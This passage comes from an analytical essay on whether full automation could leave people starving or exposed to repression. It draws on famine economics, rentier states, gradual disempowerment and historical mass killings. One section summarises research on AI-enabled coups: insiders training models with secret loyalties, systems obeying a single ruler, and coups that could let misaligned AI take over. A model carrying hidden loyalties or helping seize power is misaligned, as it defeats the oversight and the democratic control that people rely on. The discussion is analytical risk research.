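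2. They can turn this endowment into goods by growing food, selling things, working for pay or claiming benefits to which the law entitles them. Wages, prices and laws determine which baskets of goods they could end up with.
3. If at least one of those baskets contains enough food, they can eat.
4. If none of them does, they starve unless someone gives them food or they take it illegally.

In Sen's notation, x is a person's endowment, E(x) is the set of baskets of goods the person can obtain with it, and F is the set of baskets that contain enough food. The person starves if no basket is in both E(x) and F.

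This condition does not include the total food supply, which affects people indirectly, by changing the price of food or the size of their own harvest. Someone can also starve because their work is suddenly worth less, even when the harvest is normal and the shops are full. Full automation would be an extreme case, in which people could work as well as before but could no longer exchange their work for food.

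In Bangladesh in 1974, lost work led to famine even though rice output per person was higher that year than in the years just before and after. Floods had destroyed much of the seasonal work that landless labourers depended on, and the price of rice rose sharply, partly because people expected a poor harvest. Labourers starved before the floods had reduced the food supply.

### The dispute over Bengal in 1943

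Sen's best-known case is the famine of 1943 in Bengal, then a province of British India. He estimated that about 3 million people died, while later demographic estimates are roughly 2.1 million. He calculated that the food supply in 1943 was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 percent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

Purchasing power changed much more than supply. In December 1942 rice cost 13 to 14 rupees a maund (about 37 kilograms) in Calcutta. By August 1943 it cost 37 rupees, so a labourer on the same pay could buy little more than a third as much. Military spending had pushed up prices, Japan's conquest of Burma had ended imports of Burmese rice, and traders were holding back stocks in the hope of higher prices. The authorities supplied subsidised food to workers in Calcutta, who mattered to the war effort. Rural labourers, fishermen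 and transport workers were among the worst affected. Peasants who grew their own rice and sharecroppers paid in rice did better.

These labourers' purchasing power fell by about the same proportion as wages do in Korinek and Suh's simulations. The fall was deadly in Bengal because labourers there already spent most of their income on food.

Several historians and economists reject Sen's estimate of the food supply. Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that the official crop statistics were too unreliable to support it and that the real shortage was much larger. Mark Tauger later pointed to a fungal disease that damaged the rice crop of late 1942. Experimental farms recorded losses of more than half for some varieties. Cormac Ó Gráda also concludes that food was seriously short, and he blames the British authorities for putting the war ahead of relief.

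If these critics are right, Bengal is not a good example of people starving in the midst of plenty. The theory, however, does not depend on Sen's 5 percent figure. The critics' evidence helps to explain why rice became so expensive, but purchasing power and government decisions still largely determined who went without. The famine in Bangladesh is closer to the danger from automation, though the country was very poor, few labourers had savings, and the state could do little for them.

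### Hunger and famine in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) estimates that 645 million people (range 608 to 696 million), or 7.8 percent of the world's population, were hungry in 2025. That was nearly 14 million fewer than in 2024, and the third yearly fall in a row. The number of people who could not afford a healthy diet also fell, by about 108 million, but it rose slightly in the poorest countries. According to Third World Network, 66.6 percent of people in Africa and 28.9 percent in Asia could not afford a healthy diet.

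Much of this hunger fits Sen's explanation. The World Bank identifies a group of mostly poor countries where a healthy diet costs less than in the typical country, but an unusually large share of people still cannot afford it. The president of the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, made the same point in Ara's *A third of the world's population cannot afford a healthy diet*, saying that for most people the issue is now whether they can pay for food rather than whether it exists.

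A healthy diet cost 24 percent more in 2025 than in 2021, yet the number of people who could not afford one fell by 280 million. ONE's *The cost of eating healthy goes up* attributes the improvement to rising wages. Full automation would remove that protection against expensive food, and something else would have to replace it.

Famine is much rarer than hunger. The IPC, the system that UN agencies and aid groups use to classify food crises, declares a famine in an area when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, about 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger or from hunger combined with disease. The IPC confirmed a famine in part of Gaza in August 2025, and in the Sudanese cities of El Fasher and Kadugli that November. In December, after a ceasefire had let in more food, it reported that Gaza was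 no longer in famine. In February 2026 it warned that child malnutrition had passed the famine threshold in two more areas of Sudan's North Darfur region, but it did not declare a famine there.

In all these places, war had cut people off from food, and some of the armed forces used hunger as a weapon. Sen's theory does not cover such cases well, because it is about what people can obtain legally, and money is of little use in a besieged city with nothing to buy. The recent famines are therefore not evidence that unemployment in a peaceful country leads to mass death, but they do show that people can still starve when the world has plenty of food and could easily pay for relief.

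### Whether democracy prevents famine

Sen also claimed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. Elected governments have a reason to prevent famine, because voters would punish them for allowing one. Newspapers report the first deaths, so governments cannot easily claim they didn't know.

He mainly compares India and China. India had repeated famines under British rule but has avoided any on that scale since independence in 1947. When drought struck the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government created millions of temporary jobs on public works, and people could buy food with the wages. In China, tens of millions of people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, no free press contradicted them, and the government kept up its disastrous policies for three years.

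Olivier Rubin cites the Indian state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 as counterexamples, since all had elected governments. Defenders of Sen can reply that these crises killed too few people to count as major famines, or that Malawi and Niger were not yet functioning democracies. Both replies have some force, but using them after every failure would make Sen's claim very hard to test. Sudan in the late 1980s is also a difficult case, because an elected government was in power while a famine killed people in the south, where civil war had left them with almost no political influence.

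Sen accepted that democracy is much less effective against chronic hunger than against famine. He and Jean Drèze compared India's ordinary death rate with China's lower one, and calculated that the difference caused as many extra deaths in India every eight years as China's famine had caused in total. Malnutrition that kills slowly over decades usually doesn't make news or bring down a government, as a sudden famine can.

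People left without wages by full automation might have more political power than the people in these cases. Sen observed that famines rarely affect more than 5 to 10 percent of a population, so relief is cheap, but the victims are a small minority of voters. If machines did all the work, most voters would need support, and they would have enough votes to get it for as long as elections decided who governed. This would not help people in poor countries, who cannot vote in the places where the machines and their owners are.

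Abundance would make starvation very cheap to prevent. At ten times today's output, a healthy diet for everyone would cost 0.6 percent of what the world produced, so even a very unequal society could feed all its members with a modest tax or a small public fund. Millions would starve in such a world only if they were cut off almost completely from its income. This seems unlikely for citizens of a rich democracy that still works. It is a much more serious possibility for people in countries with no capital to tax, people in war zones, and anyone whose wages collapse years before a government agrees to replace them.

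## Whether citizens would keep control of how wealth is shared

Governments have always needed the people they govern to pay taxes, do the work that makes the country rich, carry out government decisions, and serve as soldiers and police. Because citizens can refuse to do these things, governments have a reason to keep them fairly content. Full automation could remove that reason just as most people came to depend on the government for their food.

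### What governments need people for

A state that relies on taxes from wages collects more when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed. If nearly all income went to the owners of machines, the state could collect most of its money from a few large companies, and it would lose almost no revenue when a citizen fell ill or never learned to read.

Work also gives people influence where they have no real vote. In 1980, striking Polish shipyard workers forced a communist government to recognise an independent trade union. If machines could do the strikers' jobs just as cheaply, a strike would put no pressure on anyone.

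Officials and soldiers can refuse orders. When nationalist officers seized Berlin in 1920, civil servants refused their orders, workers went on general strike, and the coup collapsed within days. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers sent to put down protests joined them, and the tsar soon abdicated. An AI system that ran a tax office or a police force would refuse orders only if its design or training made it do so. Replacing people who can refuse with systems that don't would help a small group seize power, and it would also weaken citizens under a government that had taken office legally.

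Being useful has never guaranteed good treatment. Slave owners depended heavily on the people they enslaved, which gave them a reason to keep those people alive but not to free them. Pensioners in most rich countries do little paid work but live fairly well. Governments therefore look after people only partly because they depend on their work.

The right to vote does not depend on being economically useful. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes corporate structures for AI agents, relies on this when it answers the worry that such agents would accumulate wealth and influence. It predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and suggests concentrating redistribution on those who lose their jobs. Automation does not remove these powers in law, but an election changes something only if the losers leave office, officials collect the taxes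 that the winners impose, and the police obey the courts. So far, officials and police have been citizens whose families and neighbours were citizens too. If AI systems did these jobs, the effect of a vote would depend on whose instructions the systems followed.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need human work and thought to run, so they have to keep people alive, capable and willing to take part. It is easy to overlook how much this dependence matters, because no society has ever done without human work.

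People influence what companies produce by spending their wages. As AI replaces their work, they have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what they want. AI systems also take over investment and purchasing decisions, because managers who make these decisions themselves are slower than competitors who leave them to AI.

The argument also applies to culture. Ideas have always depended on people to create them and pass them on, so a belief that killed its followers or left them unable to work tended to die out. AI systems can write, argue, entertain and keep people company. If they produced most of a society's culture, ideas could spread widely even if they harmed the people who held them.

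Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state needs less cooperation from its population if its taxes come from automated production and its security forces are automated. They also suggest that laws could become so complicated that only AI systems could draft or interpret them, leaving citizens with formal rights that they couldn't use without AI.

If citizens lose influence in one of these areas, it becomes harder for them to keep it in the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for laws that make them richer. Competing governments are reluctant to slow down the industry that pays for their armies. A public that gets its news and friendship from AI may see nothing wrong with any of this. Citizens could respond by giving the state more power to restrain the companies, but this would be dangerous if the state no longer depended on its citizens.

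Kulveit and colleagues describe a short path from lost influence to loss of life. People who own little and earn nothing control a shrinking share of resources. If organisations run by AI want the same land or energy, they can outbid these people, and a government that doesn't need them may not step in. The paper concludes that, at the extreme, people might be unable even to feed or protect themselves, which could happen without anyone wanting them to die. But disempowerment would have to go very far for this to happen, since feeding everyone would take only a tiny part of a rich economy's output. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence on AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment.

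*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique that its author presents as rough notes, objects mainly that the economic argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* confuses wages with income. If machines earn no wages of their own, everything they produce belongs to their human owners. Even if AI systems did earn money, people could tax it. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly found it hard to believe that no shareholder, taxpayer or corrupt politician would end up rich and able to choose what to consume. The critique also expresses doubt that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies would compete until they had lost control themselves, especially if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. Its author guesses that a world where all humans lose power, even though AI systems do what they are told, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration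 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment would lead to extinction when AI systems are obedient. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that it would lead to starvation. Even by the critique's account, only a small fraction of people would own significant capital, and everyone else, the people who would go hungry, could lose their influence.

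Another argument in the critique is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. That seems right for the early stages, when workers can still strike and governments still depend on taxpayers. Later, people would understand the problem better but have fewer ways to respond.

One possible remedy is to give everybody a personal AI system that represents their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that this would help, but objects that states and corporations are strategic actors too. They could presumably afford more and better AI than an unemployed citizen.

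### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) make a narrower argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. They claim that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for only two reasons: people bring in money, and they can affect whether those in charge stay in charge. In their view, states build schools because educated workers pay more tax, and technology companies offer engineers free meals and laundry because they could leave for a competitor. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, spending on schools and salaries no longer earns a return.

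Drago and Laine give the example of teachers, whose jobs many people expect to survive automation because parents will want a human to look after their children. They reply that this demand doesn't matter if nobody with money has a reason to fund the schools.

Drago and Laine compare this future to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens' work. They expect AI to be worse than oil in two ways. AI would replace the people an oil state still needs to run its wells, ministries and army. It also wouldn't run out as oil eventually does, so rulers would lack that reason to develop other industries. They suggest watching where states get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average developed country's revenue in 2022, according to The Intelligence Curse, whereas Saudi Arabia got about 75 percent of its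 revenue from oil.

Their starkest example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of minerals in the ground. Nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But minerals bring in no money until they are mined, and the country has also been through colonial rule, dictatorship and two devastating wars, so it is hard to tell how much of its poverty comes from rulers who do not need taxpayers.

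Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better comparison. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, note that both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

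Rulers who don't need tax revenue sometimes neglect their citizens and sometimes treat them generously. Most Omanis do not live in abject poverty, although Irwin and colleagues say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman do.

### Why some oil rulers share

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers face. Oman's government fought a revolutionary movement in the 1960s and 1970s and built clinics and schools to win people away from it. Across many countries, they find that oil states with an organised movement trying to take over the central government later provided more welfare. Over the 15 years after such a threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without one, and inequality in health and education fell. The evidence on primary schooling was mixed. They expect no such effect from short-lived protests or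 from separatist movements, which governments usually fight by military means.

The reasoning can be written as a simple condition. A ruler who cares about nothing except money and power gains from sharing if:

V + p × L > S

V is the extra revenue from having healthier and better educated citizens, p is how much sharing reduces the ruler's chance of losing power, L is what else the ruler would lose by losing power, and S is the cost of sharing. Full automation reduces V to almost zero. Drago and Laine expect p to shrink too, because AI surveillance could detect nearly every threat and autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. Eibl and Hertog list defections from the security forces among the main risks of choosing repression over welfare, and machines might not defect.

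But abundance makes S very small compared with L. In a world ten times as rich as today's, a healthy diet for everyone in a country with average output per person would cost about 0.6 percent of the country's output. If the government collects a fifth of output, that is 3 percent of its revenue. Suppose that losing power would cost the ruler one year's revenue. Feeding everyone would then be worthwhile for the ruler if it reduced the chance of losing power by more than 3 percentage points, and the threshold would be lower if the ruler also counted revenue from later years. Even a weak threat could therefore be enough to get people fed, but it would not get them anything like $150,000 a year. A ruler who felt completely secure would have no selfish reason to give them anything.

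Small payments might not prevent violence either. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that transferring large shares of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but transferring small shares can trigger it. Payments directly to people were more effective at preventing violence than payments to local governments.

### The dispute over the resource curse

Researchers disagree about whether resource wealth harms politics at all. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, criticise earlier studies for comparing countries that differ in many ways besides their oil. A country's history, for example, might explain both its dependence on oil and its bad government. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found that resources did not generally make countries less democratic. Levi reported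 when the paper came out that this contradicted the conventional wisdom.

Causation could also run the other way. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and bad institutions make countries dependent on resources. A civil war drives out factories and tourists, but oil companies may keep pumping, so oil becomes most of what the country sells.

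In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. There was no clear curse before the 1970s. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of the larger producers. Andersen and Ross think the change came from a wave of nationalisations. Until then, a few foreign companies had kept most of developing countries' oil profits. Once governments controlled this money, they could keep taxes low and pay off their supporters. In a wider review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross also finds robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian regimes last longer.

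I would expect this to matter for AI, because it suggests that the danger depends on who receives the income. -- 

Governments that collected AI profits themselves would be in the position of oil states after 1980. If private companies kept the profits, the government would still need revenue, but the companies might become more powerful than the government.

Andersen and Ross found that oil made autocracies less likely to become democracies. They did not show that oil turns established democracies into autocracies, which is the change that citizens of a rich democracy would have to fear from AI.

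### Whether Norway is a reassuring example

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that found oil and remained a democracy. The public fund that invests its oil money was worth more than $300,000 per citizen when Drago and Laine wrote. They accept that Norway escaped the resource curse, but point out that it had been a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press since 1905, long before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. This evidence is much more encouraging for today's rich democracies than for other countries.

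A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that institutions caused their different outcomes. Other countries provide mixed evidence. Botswana has depended largely on diamonds since shortly after independence and has kept holding competitive elections, and its ruling party handed over power when it lost in 2024. Venezuela had been an oil-funded democracy for four decades when it elected Hugo Chávez in 1998, and it later became authoritarian.

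Norway is also a weak test of what would happen under full automation. Only about 30 percent of its state revenue comes from oil, so the government still depends on ordinary taxpayers. It also needs Norwegians to work as teachers, nurses, police and soldiers. Norway shows that an established democracy can manage a large income from resources while it still needs its people's taxes and work, but no country has yet been able to do without them.

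### A century of social spending

Barnett and colleagues think history supports the optimists, and their first example is child labour. Poor farming families needed their children to work, but once machines had made them richer, they sent the children to school, and governments eventually banned most child labour. Barnett and colleagues expect societies to come to see adult work the same way. They think the long rise in social spending fits this expectation, because the money mostly supports people for whom work is especially hard or least productive, such as the elderly and the disabled.

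The child labour example shows that a richer society can support people who do not work. But children had working parents who loved them and paid for their food, while adults without wages would have to rely on strangers.

Pensioners are better evidence, since governments have kept paying them long after they stopped working. There are at least three explanations for this, and they have different implications for full automation:

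- **Votes.** Older people vote in large numbers. About three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with about half of those under 25. This source of influence would survive automation as long as elections did.
- **Support from workers.** Today's workers expect to grow old, and many would have to support their own parents if the state did not. Under full automation, most of the money would come from owners of capital who never expected to need a public pension.
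- **Shared norms.** Many people think that pensioners earned their benefits by working and paying in. People who had never had a job could not say this, though other norms, such as a duty to fellow citizens, might replace it.

American policy towards children and pensioners roughly suggests that votes protect people's benefits more than their future usefulness as workers does. Children will work in the future but cannot vote, while pensioners have finished working and vote at high rates. In 2021 Congress greatly increased payments to families with children, then let the increase lapse after a year. Child poverty rose from 5.2 to 12.4 percent, partly because other pandemic aid ended too. Congress has not made a comparable cut to pensions. Norms evidently matter as well, since many European countries pay generous child benefits.

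In *Growing Public* (2004), the economic historian Peter Lindert links the long rise in social spending to the spread of voting rights and ageing populations as well as to rising incomes. Eibl and Hertog cite research suggesting that threats from the left pushed European elites to expand welfare before the Second World War and during the Cold War. If rising incomes alone drove the trend, it would probably continue under full automation, but if it also depended on strikes and fear of revolution, it might weaken once people could no longer strike or rebel effectively.

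### How much political influence the rich have

Barnett and colleagues also argue that the rich have only modest influence on politics. They point to the survival of progressive taxes and to research in which campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote.

The best-known evidence that ordinary citizens have little influence over policy comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who in 2014 examined 1,779 proposed changes in American policy. They found that the average citizen's views had almost no separate effect on what the government did after accounting for what affluent people and interest groups wanted. Later researchers pointed out that affluent and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90 percent of these proposals. When the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way only slightly more often, 53 percent of the time compared with 47 percent for the middle. However,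 "affluent" here meant roughly the top tenth of earners, so the data provide little evidence about the influence of billionaires.

The survival of progressive taxes shows that the rich cannot get everything they want, but they may still get some of it. The top American income tax rate fell from 91 percent in the 1950s to 37 percent now, though few people ever paid the old rate on much of their income. The rich of the past century also needed workers, customers and soldiers. Owners of machines could be much richer relative to everyone else and would not have to worry about strikes.

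### Who the migrant workers are in the Qatar comparison

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to Qatar's citizens and AI systems to its migrant workers. But Qatar's wealth comes mainly from natural gas, which the state owns. In a closer analogy, the machines' work would correspond to the migrants' labour and capital would correspond to the gas, though in most countries private owners hold the capital.

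The comparison could therefore also be read with the owners of AI as the citizens and everybody else as the migrants, who live in a very rich country with no vote and no claim on its gas revenue. Qatar lets the migrants stay because it needs their work. When it no longer needs their work, it can send them home, but people without capital in an automated world would have no other country to go to.

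Qatar's citizens show that people can live well on income they did not earn, even under a monarch and with little formal power to insist on it. The country held its first election for part of its legislature in 2021 and abolished such elections after a referendum in 2024. Citizens are also little more than a tenth of the population, which makes it cheap to keep them loyal. Even so, their benefits are open to question. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) asked Qataris which subsidies and spending they would most want to keep, when Gulf governments were looking for ways to reform their budgets.

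### What governments and AI companies have done about sharing

By late 2026 there were many proposals for sharing the income from AI, but the measures in force were small or had other purposes. Irwin and colleagues list several ideas for taxing automation: higher corporate taxes, a levy on companies that replace workers with machines, and an end to tax deductions for investment in automation. South Korea came closest to the last idea when it reduced such a deduction in 2017. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. They also warn that AI companies can avoid existing taxes by moving ownership of their software to low-tax countries.

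The United States has enacted a small form of shared capital, though not because of AI. Under a July 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5 percent a year, this would grow to about $2,400 by the child's 18th birthday, less than a tenth of the $31,000 needed to pay for a healthy diet indefinitely at today's prices.

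Alaska has shared its oil income for much longer, through a public fund that has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. The dividend has survived, but its size depends on each year's politics, even though nearly every adult in the state can vote and receives the money.

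AI companies have made some promises of their own. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and said any profit above the cap would go to its non-profit parent for the benefit of humanity. It dropped the cap in October 2025 and gave the non-profit about 26 percent of the company, worth around $130 billion at the time. Shared equally among everyone on Earth, that would be about $16 each. The non-profit decides how to spend its money, so nobody has a legal right to any of it. Also in October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas for governments, including token taxes and national funds that own stakes in AI companies, but the list doesn't commit Anthropic or any government to act on them.

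### The political assumption behind the abundance argument

For everyone to live comfortably, as the abundance argument predicts, voters would have to be able to make governments tax the owners of machines heavily for decades, with little to bargain with except their votes. Officials, courts and security forces, whether human or machine, would have to carry out election results even when the richest and most powerful people opposed them. Established democracies have a fairly good record of doing this, but that record comes only from periods when they also needed their citizens' work.

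Preventing starvation requires much less, since a fraction of a percent of output would be enough. Whoever controls the wealth might give that up out of fear, habit or kindness. Citizens of a country that owns many machines have a good chance of getting at least that much. People elsewhere cannot vote in those countries and pose little threat to their governments, so their survival could depend on kindness alone.

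## What a small group in control of AI could do to everyone else

If AI systems do exactly what their owners tell them, the danger comes only from people. A president, a general or the head of an AI company who controlled a country's AI systems could harm everyone else in three ways. They could let people die who could have been fed (neglect). They could spy on people, imprison them and kill some of them to stay in power, while leaving most alive (repression). Or they could set out to kill a whole population (extermination). A ruler might be willing to do one of these and not the others, and the evidence about each is different.

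### Why rulers have needed many people's cooperation

A ruler needs other people to arrest or shoot thousands of civilians. In February 1986, Ferdinand Marcos, the dictator of the Philippines, sent troops against mutinous officers in Manila. Crowds of civilians blocked the roads, the troops would not attack them, and Marcos fled within days. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2017) argue that leaders who order a crackdown on unarmed civilians risk defection and insubordination, and that this risk might deter some from starting a massacre.

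Soldiers can protect people by refusing orders to attack them, but this protection is unreliable. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and the army killed at least hundreds of people. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland told his roughly 500 men that they were about to shoot the Jews of a village, and that the older men could opt out. About a dozen did so at first. The battalion killed some 1,500 people that day.

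The need for accomplices would be a strong check on a ruler who had to pick them at random. If one person in 20 would agree to take part in a massacre, to use an invented figure, the chance that ten people chosen at random would all agree is about one in 10 trillion. But rulers choose their accomplices, and people who see their comrades obey tend to obey as well. Leaders have needed enough men willing to do the killing, but not a public that wanted it. *Final Solutions* (Valentino, 2013), a study of mass killing in the 20th century, concludes that the impetus usually comes from a small group of powerful leaders, often without active support from the rest of society.

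### What changes if machines do this work

Machines could reduce the number of willing people needed to carry out an atrocity from thousands to a handful. A ruler with automated police would not have to recruit or pay human officers, or worry that they would refuse to attack relatives in a crowd. Fewer people would know about the plan, so fewer could leak it or warn the victims.

Surveillance technology has not yet removed a government's need for people to carry out repression. When the Chinese government detained probably a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang from 2017, it used cameras and software to decide whom to investigate. But it still needed people to staff the checkpoints and guard the camps, and it advertised around 100,000 security jobs in the region in about a year. Even an automated army would at first need people to repair its machines and make their parts.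 Those workers could refuse, but full automation would remove the need for them.

Machines could also refuse orders more reliably than soldiers do. If developers trained every military AI system to reject orders to fire on peaceful crowds, a ruler could not get round this by picking a more obedient regiment. Anthropic publishes principles under which its Claude models should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, although outsiders cannot easily check how dependable such training is. Automation therefore moves the decision whether to refuse from many soldiers to whoever trains the systems and can change them afterwards.

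### AI-enabled coups

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group might use this change to seize power, even in an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors:

- **Loyalty to one person.** A head of state might insist that military and government AI systems obey him personally, and then replace the officials who would have resisted an illegal order.
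- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI company might train a model to serve them while it appears to serve its users. If governments and armies adopted it, they would be relying on systems that somebody else controlled.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people might have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design, persuasion or hacking, perhaps because their company was the first to automate its own research.

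Someone who controlled the training of an army's AI systems could prepare a coup for years without asking anyone to betray their country, whereas an ordinary plotter has to win over soldiers who could expose the plot.

To reduce these risks, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies and governments adopt rules under which AI systems refuse to help with coups, and that military systems obey the law rather than an individual. Independent auditors should check AI systems for secret loyalties, and strong security should stop insiders from tampering with models. More than one organisation should have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that others can defend themselves. Governments have reason to want protection from disloyal AI companies but less reason to restrain themselves, so courts and legislatures would have to insist on rules that also bind the head of state.

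AI systems could also disobey the plotter during the coup itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter has to trust AI systems to seize power, and cannot easily use people to keep those systems in check at the same time. A coup could therefore make it easier for misaligned AI to take over. If the AI systems did hand power to the person who ordered the coup, that would be some evidence that developers had made them obedient.

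A successful coup would not have to lead to mass death. Most people who have seized power by force have ruled the population rather than wiped it out, and someone with secure control of AI would need another reason to kill people.

### Why governments have killed large populations

Most researchers who study political violence think that leaders use mass killing to achieve particular aims. Valentino defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. He argues that leaders use it to counter threats and solve what they see as their hardest problems, and he gives much less weight to ethnic hatred and undemocratic government than earlier explanations did. In *Final Solutions*, a review of Valentino's book in Wilson Quarterly, Gregory Stanton objects that the choice of cases favours this thesis and that ethnic hatred matters too. The two explanations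 can be combined, because hatred often determines which group leaders see as a threat.

Good statistical evidence links war and perceived threats to mass killing. In *Draining the Sea* (2004), Valentino and two co-authors examined 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was often a calculated strategy against guerrillas. Guerrillas depend on local people for food, shelter and information, so a government that cannot defeat them directly may attack the people who supply them. Perkoski and Chenoweth found that mass killing is more likely when foreign states give dissidents material aid, which violent insurgencies often use to buy weapons.

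Ideology can make people seem threatening even when they have done nothing. The Khmer Rouge killed Cambodians for being educated or for having lived in cities, because it believed they could not belong to the peasant society it wanted. In a 2003 study, the political scientist Barbara Harff examined 126 civil wars and regime collapses, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. The risk was higher where rulers held an ideology that excluded part of the population, where the government was autocratic, and where the country traded little with other countries.

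Settlers and colonial governments have also killed people for their land. In California after the gold rush of 1848, state-funded militias and private gangs killed thousands of Native Americans whose land settlers wanted. Settlers forced some Native Californians to work, but the economy did not depend on their survival because settlers could bring in other workers.

### Whether being economically useless makes people targets

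*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) is the most direct test of whether unproductive people are in more danger. In its model, a group in power can kill other people to leave more of the income from natural resources for the survivors, but it loses what the victims would have produced. The model predicts that mass killing is most likely where resource income is large, society is polarised, rules limit how rulers can divide the income, and labour productivity is low. The researchers report that data on countries and on ethnic groups support the role of oil, gas, diamonds and other key factors.

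A fully automated country would combine very unproductive labour with a very large income from capital. The worrying evidence about this combination comes from countries where the rulers were usually far from secure and the income at stake was much smaller than in an automated economy. Low productivity also goes with poverty and weak government, which are dangerous in themselves.

Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether being productive protects people. Many victims of mass killing were highly productive. The Ottoman government destroyed communities of Armenian merchants and craftsmen, and Stalin's government deported the Soviet Union's more successful peasants, many of whom died. Sometimes victims' usefulness delayed their deaths. The Germans kept the Jewish ghetto in Łódź running until August 1944, longer than any other large ghetto in occupied Poland, because its workshops supplied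 their army. They then deported nearly everyone who was left, most of them to Auschwitz.

Nazi Germany also killed people explicitly because they could not work. Between January 1940 and August 1941, doctors and officials gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people, whom they selected using forms that recorded what work each patient could do. A statistician calculated that the killings would save nearly 900 million Reichsmarks over ten years. Hitler stopped the gassings after protests, most famously by a Catholic bishop, but medical staff went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Other countries at the time also had patients who could not work, and some sterilised them by force, but they did not kill them in this way. Germany differed in its ideology, in which such people were a burden on the nation's health.

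### The German plan to starve Soviet cities

The German plan to starve much of the Soviet population is one of the best-documented cases of deliberate starvation, because the planners recorded it in writing. Herbert Backe, a senior official in the food ministry, wanted to feed the German army and public with grain from Ukraine and southern Russia. That meant cutting off the Soviet cities and northern regions that normally ate it. According to the minutes of a meeting on 2 May 1941, seven weeks before the invasion, officials accepted that tens of millions of people would starve as a result. In guidelines issued later that month, officials described tens of millions of people as "superfluous" and expected them to die or move to Siberia.

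The plan combined nearly all the motives that researchers find elsewhere. Germany was at war, and its leaders remembered the hunger of the First World War. They wanted the land for German settlers, and their ideology treated Slavs as inferior and Jews as enemies. Germany was one of the world's richer countries, so national wealth alone did not prevent it.

The German army besieged Leningrad, where hunger and cold killed about 800,000 or more civilians. It also let some 2 million Soviet prisoners of war die by early 1942, mostly of hunger and disease. The prisoners' chances of survival depended partly on whether they were useful. In November 1941 the army's quartermaster general said that prisoners who did not work had to starve. Once German industry ran short of workers, the authorities fed prisoners somewhat better and the death rate fell, although it remained very high.

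The Germans killed fewer people than they had planned, partly because they had too few soldiers to seal off whole cities. Many people walked to the countryside to find food or bought it on the black market. Automated guards and drones could have prevented both.

### Which motives would survive in a very rich society

The reasoning behind these cases can be written as a rough condition. A ruler with no moral scruples gains from killing a person if:

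g + d > v + k

Here g is what the ruler would give up to keep the person alive, including any land the ruler wants, and d is the danger the person poses. v is what they would produce for the ruler, and k covers the resources needed to kill them and the risk of revolt, foreign attack or punishment. Full automation reduces v to almost zero, and armed machines reduce k. But abundance makes g very small if the person only needs food, and surveillance reduces d.

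Suppose a country's output is worth 1,000 units. Feeding everyone would take about 6 units, by the earlier estimate for a tenfold richer world, but if the law entitled citizens to half the output, their deaths would save the ruler up to 500. Yet a ruler strong enough to kill everyone could also stop the payments, which is much easier and less risky. Greed therefore explains why a ruler might take people's income better than it explains why the ruler would then kill them.

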